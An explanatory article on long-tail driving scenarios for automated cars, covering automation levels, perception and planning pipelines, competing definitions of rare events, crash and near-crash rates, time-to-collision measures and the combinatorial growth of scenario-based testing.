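# Long-tail driving scenarios: why rare road events are hard to list, measure, learn and perceive

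## How does an automated car turn sensor data into driving?

Long-tail driving scenarios are road situations that are individually rare but collectively important for safety. Examples include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, a driver running a red light, and two cars narrowly missing each other. Human drivers meet such situations occasionally and mostly cope with them, but they remain a weak point for automated cars, in which software does some or all of the driving. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current systems manage orderly surroundings but falter in long-tail scenarios. This is partly because of how engineers build and train the software, and partly because of how people measure its safety.

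### Levels of automation and the operating domain

The word "automated" covers very different products, usually classified by the six levels in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. Level 0 means no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with speed, steering or both while a person drives and watches the road. This is called driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". NHTSA notes that Level 3 features are not widely available to buy.

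The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 once its owner switches the feature off. For rare events, the step from Level 2 to Level 4 matters most. When a driver-assistance system meets something it cannot handle, there is a person behind the wheel who can take over, though they may not be paying attention, whereas a driverless car has no driver on board to do so.

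Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain. The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this as the conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, including limits on place, weather, time of day and type of road. Guidance from the University of York adds that the car must detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. The guidance also allows developers to narrow the domain if they cannot show that the car is safe enough within it.

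In Los Angeles, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google, served a 210-square-mile region until November 2026, when it added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Riders still cannot take a Waymo to the city's main airport. This seems to have more to do with talks with airport officials than with engineering, so a service map is only a rough guide to a design domain.

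Restricting the domain to certain conditions eliminates some rare events. A service that never runs in snow doesn't have to handle it. But other rare events can still happen in the permitted conditions, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus on a dry street at noon.

### From sensors to steering

A car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a junction 40 metres ahead, which it will reach in three seconds. The light is green. An oncoming van is waiting to turn left across the car's path, a cyclist is riding near the kerb, and a woman is standing at the crossing.

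An automated car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars do this with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture the colour of traffic lights and the lettering on signs, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view. Tesla, the electric carmaker, uses cameras alone, which many experts and rivals consider unreliable in poor visibility, according to *Tesla*, a report in the Austrian magazine *trend*. Both setups produce raw data, which consists of grids of pixels and, with lidar, clouds of points in space. The car has not yet identified any objects, such as a van, in this data.

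Perception turns the raw data into a description of what is around the car. One entry might be "van, 55 metres ahead, stationary, left indicator on". The same van appears in many frames, so the system keeps a running record of it, called a track. Waymo adds a detailed stored map of the streets as another input, which leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. Perception outputs a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, together with the lanes and the state of the traffic light.

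The prediction stage uses that list to forecast how each road user will move over the next few seconds. Each could move in more than one way, so the system forecasts a small set of possible paths for the van, the cyclist and the woman, and gives each path a probability. For example, it might give a 97% probability to the van waiting and 3% to it turning (these numbers are illustrative). The next stage receives these paths and their probabilities.

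Planning then selects the car's own path. It might compare holding 30 miles an hour with easing off to 25 and moving half a metre away from the cyclist, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, progress and comfort. The path is a series of timed positions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset built from Waymo's driving logs, uses paths that cover five seconds at four positions a second. The last step, control, converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

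The cycle then repeats with new data. The cameras in that dataset record ten frames a second, so a car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about 1.3 metres between frames.

### Staged systems and end-to-end models

For years engineers built these stages as separate programs and joined them in a chain. The advantage is that people can inspect a staged system. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can open the object list and find the phantom obstacle. But each hand-over loses information, a drawback that Yu and colleagues stress. If the list has no field for "looking at her phone", the prediction stage cannot use that fact about the woman at the crossing, and if perception misses her altogether, no later stage can add her.

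An end-to-end model removes the hand-overs by using one trained network to map sensor data to a driving path, and nobody specifies what the intermediate description should contain. Xu and colleagues say the main advantages are simplicity and scale, since people no longer have to label every object in the training data by hand. Tesla replaced its staged code with this design a few years ago. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who conceded that the staged approach was much easier to debug but said his team had found human values very hard to write down as code. The start-up Wayve also trains a single network for the whole task.

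End-to-end models lack the object list that an engineer could inspect. Waymo argues that a network going straight from pixels to steering commands is a black box, and that a company that cannot see how the network produces its decisions will struggle to earn trust in them.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system its cars now use. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data into both objects and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than set by a programmer. A slower component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

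Waymo's system still has roughly the same stages, but Waymo trains the components together, so a mistake in the final path leads to corrections in all of them. Understanding AI also quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is designed. The publication argues that both camps exaggerate their differences, and points out that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". That assessment seems right from what outsiders can tell, though Tesla and Wayve have disclosed little about how their models work internally.

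Both designs carry passengers without a driver in 2026. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and gives more than 500,000 rides a week. Tesla's driverless taxis run in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla taxi still has a safety driver. Tesla's fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by July, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, and nearly 2 million by the end of September. Customer-owned Teslas still offer only driver assistance. The company says it may let them drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its taxi zones.

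### Training on recorded driving

The learned parts of all these systems get much of their skill from recordings. A training example in Xu and colleagues' dataset contains views from eight cameras, a simple route command (straight on, left or right), the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the path it actually took over the next five. The model proposes a path of its own. A common measure of its error is the average distance between the proposed points $\hat{p}_t$ and the recorded points $p_t$:

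$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error on one example, then repeats this for a great many more. Early recordings came largely from human drivers. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and it supplements the recordings with practice in simulation, where the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

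A model that learns this way depends heavily on its recordings, which mostly show uneventful driving. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 88% of the samples in nuScenes, a public collection that many researchers use, came from daytime and 89% from driving straight ahead. Xu and colleagues point to studies in which a program did well on nuScenes without any camera images, by extending the car's recent motion into the future.

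### Tails and rates

Counts like these describe a distribution, or how often each kind of event occurs. Daytime driving in a straight line is common, while the tail consists of everything that rarely occurs. Ordinary conditions can combine into a rare case even when nobody does anything unexpected. In nuScenes, 12% of samples are at night, 20% are in rain and 11% are in turns. If these conditions were independent, turns on rainy nights would make up about 0.27% of the dataset, or about 75 of its 28,130 samples.

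How often a car meets a rare event depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Suppose there were ten kinds, each of which occurred once in 100 million miles. A car would meet one of the ten every 10 million miles or so, and its designers could reasonably give them low priority. Now suppose there were 100,000 kinds, each equally rare. The car would meet one every 1,000 miles, which for many motorists is about once a month, and it would almost always be a kind that the car had not met before. Statisticians call this second pattern a heavy tail. Whether driving has a heavy tail is an empirical question, but Xu and colleagues offer a first idea of the proportions. An automatic search of 6.39 million miles of Waymo's logs picked out 6,888 miles as long-tail, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

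Safety analysts also express risk as events per mile. Multiplying that rate by a distance gives the expected number of events. Raw counts mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo's taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but the company's reported crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers on comparable streets is 3.77. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 182 for Waymo's cars. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The benchmark also depends on judgement, because Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of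 injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

A crash rate means little unless we know which roads it covers and how severe the crashes are. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the same people's crash rate could more than triple if they drove in a different operating domain. Deaths are much rarer than injury crashes. The US had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The 2025 rate is one death per 91 million miles or so, compared with one injury crash per 265,000 miles or so on Waymo's human benchmark.

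Xiao and colleagues claim that long-tail scenarios are hard to deal with for three reasons: their details combine in too many ways to list, conventional statistical methods can't model them, and they often violate the assumptions about coherence in space and time that perception models contain. They assert these claims in a single paragraph and don't test them. Their experiments test whether simulated hard cases improve a driving model.

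## What counts as a long-tail scenario, and how rare is one?

Xiao and colleagues describe long-tail scenarios as events that are infrequent in natural driving but highly varied and complex. Their examples include near-collisions, such as a car narrowly missing someone who suddenly crosses the road, pedestrians who appear abruptly during a sharp turn, and drivers who run red lights. These are easy to recognise, but they are defined by different criteria, and a single event could meet all three. A near-collision is an outcome, whereas running a red light breaks a rule and may have no outcome if the junction is empty. An abrupt appearance depends on where the observer is, since a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus may have been in plain view of everyone except the approaching driver.

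Researchers disagree about which driving events belong to the long tail. Some define it by how often an event happens, and others by what the event demands of the car, whether the training data contain it, or how much harm it could do. The paper's claims about statistics and coherence are untested, and testing them requires knowing which events they cover.

Whether an event counts as long-tail depends on the definition. For example, a car on a lit city street might move into the left lane on a rainy night to prepare for a left turn, with nobody close to it. Xiao and colleagues would not call this long-tail. They divide common driving into easy and hard scenarios, and they class night and heavy rain as hard. Their long tail is a separate group of 13 categories, including jaywalking pedestrians, sudden cut-ins and roadworks, although most motorists meet roadworks fairly often.

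### Counting how often it happens

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, would classify the same lane change as long-tail. They built KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios from south-west Germany, and chose part of it using the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a few causes account for most effects. They used nuScenes to represent ordinary driving, ranked its categories from most to least common, added up their shares until they reached 80%, and counted the remaining categories as the long tail.

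Daylight driving makes up about 88% of nuScenes, which is above the 80% mark, so all night driving counts as long-tail. Driving straight ahead and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, so overtaking and lane changes count too. In the new dataset, overtaking and lane changes also happen at over 100 kilometres an hour, while the top speed in nuScenes is about 60. The team added road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather without applying the 80% rule. They also included some ordinary driving at junctions, which they acknowledge is an exception, to test whether a model follows instructions.

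Unlike most uses of "long tail", the rule is explicit and repeatable, but the result depends heavily on the reference data and the cut-off. Xiao and colleagues count 22,548 of the 28,130 nuScenes samples as sunny, or 80.16%. If we applied the same rule to weather, rain would be long-tail. If 45 of those sunny samples had been rainy, the sunny share would have dropped below 80% and rain would have counted as ordinary. Night driving makes up about one in eight nuScenes samples, which is not rare in the everyday sense.

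Xu and colleagues selected the scenarios in Waymo's dataset by writing criteria for categories such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. They describe the resulting scenarios as occurring in less than 0.03% of daily driving, but they did not measure how often each kind occurs in order to select them.

The criteria are fairly specific. The "pedestrians" category, for instance, includes people crossing when weather or another object makes them hard to see, and people whose unexpected behaviour forces the car to avoid a collision. The "intersections" category includes encounters with road users who break the law at traffic lights. A program searched the driving logs for matches, using labels that other software had already attached to objects and their movements. For one category, the team used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. Human reviewers then removed whatever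 they did not consider long-tail.

The 0.03% comes from the search of Waymo's logs mentioned earlier, in which the program picked out 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles and the reviewers kept about 30% of those:

$$6{,}888 \times 0.30 \approx 2{,}066 \text{ miles}, \qquad \frac{2{,}066}{6{,}391{,}012} \approx 0.032\%$$

That is about one mile in 3,100. This figure probably underestimates how much driving meets the criteria, because the reviewers could discard false alarms but could not recover anything the program had missed. The program also relied on labels from perception software, so it might have missed cases involving objects that the software overlooked, which may be some of the most interesting ones.

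A share of one mile in 3,100 also does not mean one event every 3,100 miles. Each clip in the dataset lasts 20 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a sixth of a mile in that time. If the 2,066 miles consisted entirely of such clips, there would be about 12,400 of them, or one every 515 miles. The true number depends on speeds and clip lengths that Xu and colleagues do not give for this set of logs.

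To compare their dataset with others, Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. The most extreme tenth of their scenes averaged about 93. This is an odd measure of rarity, because the scoring instructions covered complexity and risk as well as long-tail factors, and nobody counted how often the events occurred.

The lane change on a wet night would not qualify under Waymo's criteria, because rain and darkness are not enough by themselves. The scene would also need something such as a blocked lane or another vehicle coming dangerously close. The same event therefore counts as long-tail in one dataset but not the other, even though both definitions are based on frequency. The size of the tail also differs between them. Night driving alone makes up about 12% of nuScenes, roughly 370 times the share that Waymo's reviewers accepted as long-tail.

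### What the car has to do

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts something unusual as long-tail only if it changes what the car does. A couch at the roadside doesn't qualify if the car drives as it otherwise would, but a couch in the lane that makes the car brake or steer around it does.

The team started with logs from Motional, a developer of driverless cars, whose engineers had already filtered them for interesting material. They cut the logs into 30-second clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro score more than 100,000 of them from 1 to 10. The instructions define the scores as follows:

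| Score | What happens in the clip |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving, with nothing unusual |
| 3–4 | Something mildly unusual, but the car's behaviour hardly changes |
| 5–6 | The car clearly has to adjust, for example by yielding or slowing, without an immediate conflict |
| 7–8 | The car has to manage raised risk, for example by braking hard or making an evasive lane change |
| 9–10 | An extremely rare event, such as an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard |

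Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Of these, 81.3% score 5 or 6, 18.3% score 7 or 8, and only 0.4%, about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. Most of this long-tail dataset therefore consists of moderately awkward driving, and roadworks make up a large part of it. Huang and colleagues warn that the proportions do not reflect how often these events occur on the road.

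The lane change in the rain would score between 1 and 4, and the team would leave it out. The same movement around a stalled lorry would probably score 5 or 6. The score seems more useful to an engineer than the share of driving that happens at night, because it separates conditions that matter from those that are only uncommon.

However, the score depends on how the recording car behaved. Suppose a child is about to run into the road but stops at the kerb, and the car drives past at a steady speed because neither its software nor its driver has noticed her. The clip shows a visible hazard and no reaction, and Gemini's instructions call for a lower score in that case. The method is therefore better at finding hazards that the driver or software responded to than ones they both missed. At this stage, Gemini also received only front-camera footage at one frame a second, so it could easily miss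 something brief or off to the side.

### What the training data leave out

The industry commonly uses "edge case" to mean an unusual situation that a system may handle badly. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, instead defines it in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing from the car's training data or under-represented in them. This can include situations that are common or that people don't consider rare.

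Researchers call such situations out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train a model. Koopman distinguishes between situations far outside the training data and those in a gap within it. If the data covers dry and wet roads, a frozen road is far outside it. A road that is still damp after rain is in the gap, and the software might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. An event can also belong to the same distribution as the training data but be so rare that the sample doesn't include it, which Koopman compares to studying a million lottery tickets and never seeing the grand prize.

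Some edge cases contain only familiar objects. A person with a hand on a stop sign could be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed post or a construction worker holding the sign. The car should stop for the pedestrian, let them cross and then go, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. The training data surely contain people, poles and stop signs, but they may not contain enough examples of these two arrangements for a model to learn the difference.

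By this definition, whether the lane change on a wet night is an edge case depends on which car is making it. It would be an edge case for a car trained only on sunny days, but may well be routine for one that had driven through several winters in Seattle. It could also stop being an edge case after the next software update. The definition makes sense to an engineer who has the training data, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because companies generally do not publish theirs.

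Koopman goes further and argues that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has, by definition, met an edge case. He acknowledges that some people would object, and the objection seems fair. A model can get something wrong after seeing plenty of examples of it, and anyone using this definition would then blame the data for what might be a fault in the model's design or training objective. The narrower definition, in which an edge case is something the data under-represent, is more useful because a company can check for it before anything goes wrong.

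### How much harm could follow

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people discuss the long-tail challenge without clearly defining it. They propose focusing on safety-critical events, which are rare but provide nearly everything a model can learn about safety from driving data. They class all other events as normal. Near-misses count as critical along with crashes, because a model has to learn from successful escapes as well as failures. A single crash recording can contain both kinds of event. If a car drives normally for nine seconds before another driver swerves at it, those nine seconds are normal data.

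In a later version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that the problem is that critical events are so infrequent, in an environment with so many variables, that the useful information gets buried. They consider the shape of the distribution, including whether its tail is long, "not essential".

This conflicts with Koopman's view that the heavy tail is central because its many rare events together carry too much risk to ignore. They disagree partly because they are trying to solve different problems. If there were only ten kinds of dangerous event, all very rare, a model that learned from ordinary driving would still hardly ever see them, so the difficulty Liu and Feng describe would remain. But engineers could list all ten and build a test for each, which they could not do in the same way for 100,000 kinds. The shape of the tail may therefore have little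 effect on how hard it is to learn one rare event, but it matters a great deal for whether fixing events one at a time can ever be enough.

Liu and Feng would class the lane change on a wet night as normal. If a van in the next lane swerved towards the car halfway through, and the car braked hard and missed it by half a second, they would class the event as critical. Waymo's criteria would cover it as a cut-in, and Huang and colleagues' instructions would rate it at least 7 or 8. Wagner and colleagues would already have included the lane change because it was dark. Only Koopman's definition would still depend on the training data. The definitions mostly agree about dramatic events but disagree about mild ones, which are far more numerous.

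### Putting a number on a near miss

"Safety-critical" needs a threshold. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) explains why a simple division into correct and incorrect driving will not do. If an out-of-control lorry is approaching from behind and a car escapes by running a red light, with no further consequences, did the car drive correctly? The answer depends on who else was nearby and on how the rules treat exceptions. The paper's alternative is to give each traffic situation $x$ a continuous safety value $f(x)$ and ask how likely it is that this value falls below a chosen threshold $\gamma$:

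$$p = P\big(f(X) < \gamma\big)$$

The main example of $f$ in that paper is the smallest time to collision during an encounter. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car travelling at speed $v_1$ behind a slower vehicle at speed $v_2$, with a gap of $d$ between them, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_1 - v_2}$$

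A car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), 18 metres behind a van travelling at 20 (8.9 metres a second), has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of the same car, the time is 1.1 seconds. If two cars are travelling at 70 miles an hour, one five metres behind the other, the formula gives no finite value because the gap is not closing, even though the driver behind is in serious danger if the one in front brakes.

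Time to collision also works badly when two paths cross without the road users ever being on course to hit each other. Imagine a driver who runs a red light and clears the middle of the junction 0.8 seconds before another car gets there. If both hold a steady speed, a forecast will always show the first driver getting through in time, so it never predicts a collision. Post-encroachment time captures this case. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second one entering it:

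$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

Here the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, or about 11 metres of travel at 30 miles an hour. The measure requires both road users to pass through the same patch of road. If a car brakes and stops a metre short of a pedestrian, it has not entered the patch, so the event has no meaningful post-encroachment time until the car moves on. The danger in that case would have shown up in the time to collision.

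Both measures also assume that software can tell what the objects are and where they are going. Xu and colleagues point out that time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, which has no fixed outline. Huang and colleagues calculate it from recordings of how an object moved next where they can. Otherwise they assume a constant velocity, which they warn makes the labels less reliable in complicated interactions.

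### How often do drivers nearly crash?

One of the best-known attempts to count near-collisions is the 100-Car Study, in which researchers fitted ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors and recorded about a year of driving. Neale, Dingus and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings* that they wanted an unusually detailed record of what happens before a crash. Police reports cannot provide this for near-collisions, because people don't report them.

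Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports on 241 drivers who covered about 2 million miles. The cars recorded 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. The study counted any physical contact as a crash, including hitting a kerb, and defined a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid, severe evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The police heard about only 15 of the 82 crashes. There were about nine near-crashes for every crash, and about 51 for every crash that reached the police.

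The definition leaves out close calls in which nobody braked or swerved hard, so the red-light runner who gets through with 0.8 seconds to spare might not count. The total is therefore lower than it would be if the researchers had also counted narrow margins. People reviewing a recording can also disagree about whether a manoeuvre was severe, and there is no damage to check afterwards.

Averages also hide large differences between drivers. About 7% of drivers in the study had no crash, near-crash or incident, and younger drivers had higher near-crash rates than older ones.

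Crashes are far less common than near-crashes, so their rates are harder to estimate from one study. With 15 police-reported crashes in 2 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 80,000 miles to one per 240,000. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) gives a US estimate of one crash per 160,000 miles, in the middle of that range. For deaths, Liu and Feng use a round figure of one per 100 million miles. They also give a rate of about one per 50,000 miles for "disengagements" in California in 2021. In a disengagement, a test car's software hands control back to the person on board, or that person takes over.

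| Event | Miles per event (approx.) | Events per million miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident needing a milder evasive manoeuvre | 240 | 4,150 | Virginia Tech |
| Near-crash | 2,600 | 380 | Virginia Tech |
| Long-tail mile in Waymo's logs | 3,100 | 320 | Xu and colleagues |
| Any physical contact, including kerbs | 24,000 | 41 | Virginia Tech |
| Disengagement of a test car, 2021 | 50,000 | 20 | Liu and Feng |
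| Police-reported crash | 133,000 | 7.5 | Virginia Tech |
| Crash, US estimate | 160,000 | 6.3 | *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* |
| Death | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | Liu and Feng |

People call nearly everything in this table "rare", although the rates of near-crashes and deaths differ by a factor of about 38,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have four or five near-crashes a year at the study's average rate, a police-reported crash about every 11 years, and a fatal crash about every 8,000 years. The near-crash rate and Waymo's long-tail rate are almost identical, probably by coincidence. The first counts events, while the second counts miles, many of which involve awkward situations in which nobody came close to crashing.

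These gaps affect what a company can learn from its own driving. Waymo had reported 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. If one mile in 3,100 is long-tail, about 88,000 of those miles would be, which is plenty for studying roadworks or cut-ins as a group. At Liu and Feng's rate for human drivers, the same distance would include fewer than three deaths, so an unusual kind of fatal crash might not appear at all.

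Red-light running doesn't fit easily into a table of miles because it can only happen at traffic lights. A better base rate would be violations per signal change. If a driver ran the light at one change in 500, and a taxi in a city centre was present for three changes a mile, the taxi would encounter a violation about every 170 miles (both numbers are illustrative). Most of these violations would be harmless because the driver would cross just after the light changed, before anyone else had moved. Counting violations would therefore be a poor way to measure danger, though counting only deaths would miss nearly all of the violations.

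Pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles are also hard to count. Crash records omit the many more people who stepped out, saw the car and stepped back than were hit, so they cannot be used to work out how often a car will encounter someone appearing this way. Camera footage could be used, but only if reviewers agreed on how sudden an appearance must be to count.

### "Edge case" as an excuse

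Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" to deflect attention from embarrassing news stories, as though rare situations were of little concern for safety. He argues that a rare event with severe consequences still needs a response, and that an event that could have hurt someone is a safety problem even if, by luck, nobody was hurt.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US road safety regulator NHTSA, said in July 2026 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" In a letter to developers of driverless systems dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a shortcoming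 in what a system can do, as opposed to a broken part.

Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported that the details point towards Waymo, which has the country's largest driverless taxi fleet. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but that it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company for this. NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, quoted much of the letter but left out the sentence about edge cases.

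Morrison gave no figures for how often cars meet emergency scenes, so his sentence is better read as a claim about responsibility than as a measurement. A motorist may go months without having to drive around a fire engine. But if cars met such scenes once every 20,000 miles, to take an illustrative figure, Waymo's cars would have met more than 13,000 in their 271.3 million miles, so the company should expect them.

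Koopman would apparently keep the label that Morrison rejects. If a car's training has not prepared it for flares and fire hoses, an emergency scene is an edge case for that car, however common such scenes are in its city. He treats whether the company should have dealt with it beforehand as a separate question. There is some evidence on that question in the criteria that Xu and colleagues published in 2025 for finding long-tail scenarios in Waymo's logs, which include emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over.

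## Why can the scenarios not simply be listed?

Engineers could add every category they can think of to criteria like those of Xu and colleagues, then test a car on each one. Many do something like this, and it finds real faults. But an entry such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" covers an enormous number of different events, and a car that handles most of them may still fail in some.

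### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle, and gives each one a range. In this example, it also requires the truck to be ahead of the car. Engineers can add how often each value occurs on real roads. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter to a number, and only a concrete scenario can become a test.

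Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Testers therefore have to pick representative values.

Many engineers decide which parameters to include by using a six-layer model that grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen et al., 2020) extended the model to cities. The right-hand column below applies it to a woman who steps out from behind a parked van.

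| Layer | What it covers | Parameters in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Lane width |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, plants, guardrails, street lamps | Distance to the nearest street lamp |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings | How far a barrier juts into the lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Car's speed, woman's walking speed, her distance from the car when she steps out, length of the van |
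| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy roads | Rainfall, brightness |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages | Time since the lights changed |

The boundaries between layers can be unintuitive. For example, a tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it is lying in the road. Scholtes and colleagues wanted the model to describe what is physically there, so it leaves out what road users intend or are likely to do. The model works well as a checklist of where to look for parameters, but it doesn't limit how many an engineer will find.

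### Ten parameters with ten values each

The example has ten parameters. If testers try ten values of each, they get

$$10^{10} = 10{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

concrete scenarios. At one second of simulation each, the full set would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish it in under four months, but three more parameters, such as the slope of the road, the wear on the tyres and the colour of the woman's coat, would push the time back up to 317 years.

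Most of these runs would be a waste of time. If the woman steps out 90 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 miles an hour, the car can easily stop in time. Discarding 99.9% of the scenarios would leave 10 million, which one computer could run in about 116 days, but testers would have to know in advance which ones were harmless. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) that sorting scenarios into classes saves effort only when someone can give a sound argument for leaving a class out.

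Mathematicians call this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng cite a general result for a function of $d$ variables, each of which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. To find the function's average or its worst value to within an error $\varepsilon$, a grid needs a number of evaluations of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, this is the same 10 billion. Halving the grid spacing would multiply the work by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and increase the time from 317 years to about 325,000.

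Even that result assumes that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the inputs can change the output only by a limited amount. Testers can then use the result at one grid point to estimate the results nearby. Braking distance behaves like this. Learned perception may not, since small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that testers cannot easily assume smoothness for such systems. Suppose the sun blinds a camera only at 6 to 9 degrees above the horizon (an illustrative range). A grid with points at 5 and 10 degrees would miss the problem.

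Some testers choose values by how often they occur in traffic, which makes the tests more realistic. Neurohr and colleagues object that unlikely combinations can be the critical ones, so this approach may remove the cases the testers were looking for.

### What the grid leaves out

The grid fixes how the encounter starts, but the woman can change her mind. If she can walk on, stop or turn back every half second for five seconds, she has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences of actions. Combined with the grid, these sequences give about 590 trillion scenarios, which would take nearly 19 million years to simulate. Real people can also act at any moment, not just every half second.

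Testers can avoid this by scripting the whole encounter. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix complete trajectories. A scripted trajectory makes a test easy to repeat, but the woman cannot hesitate when she sees the car slow down.

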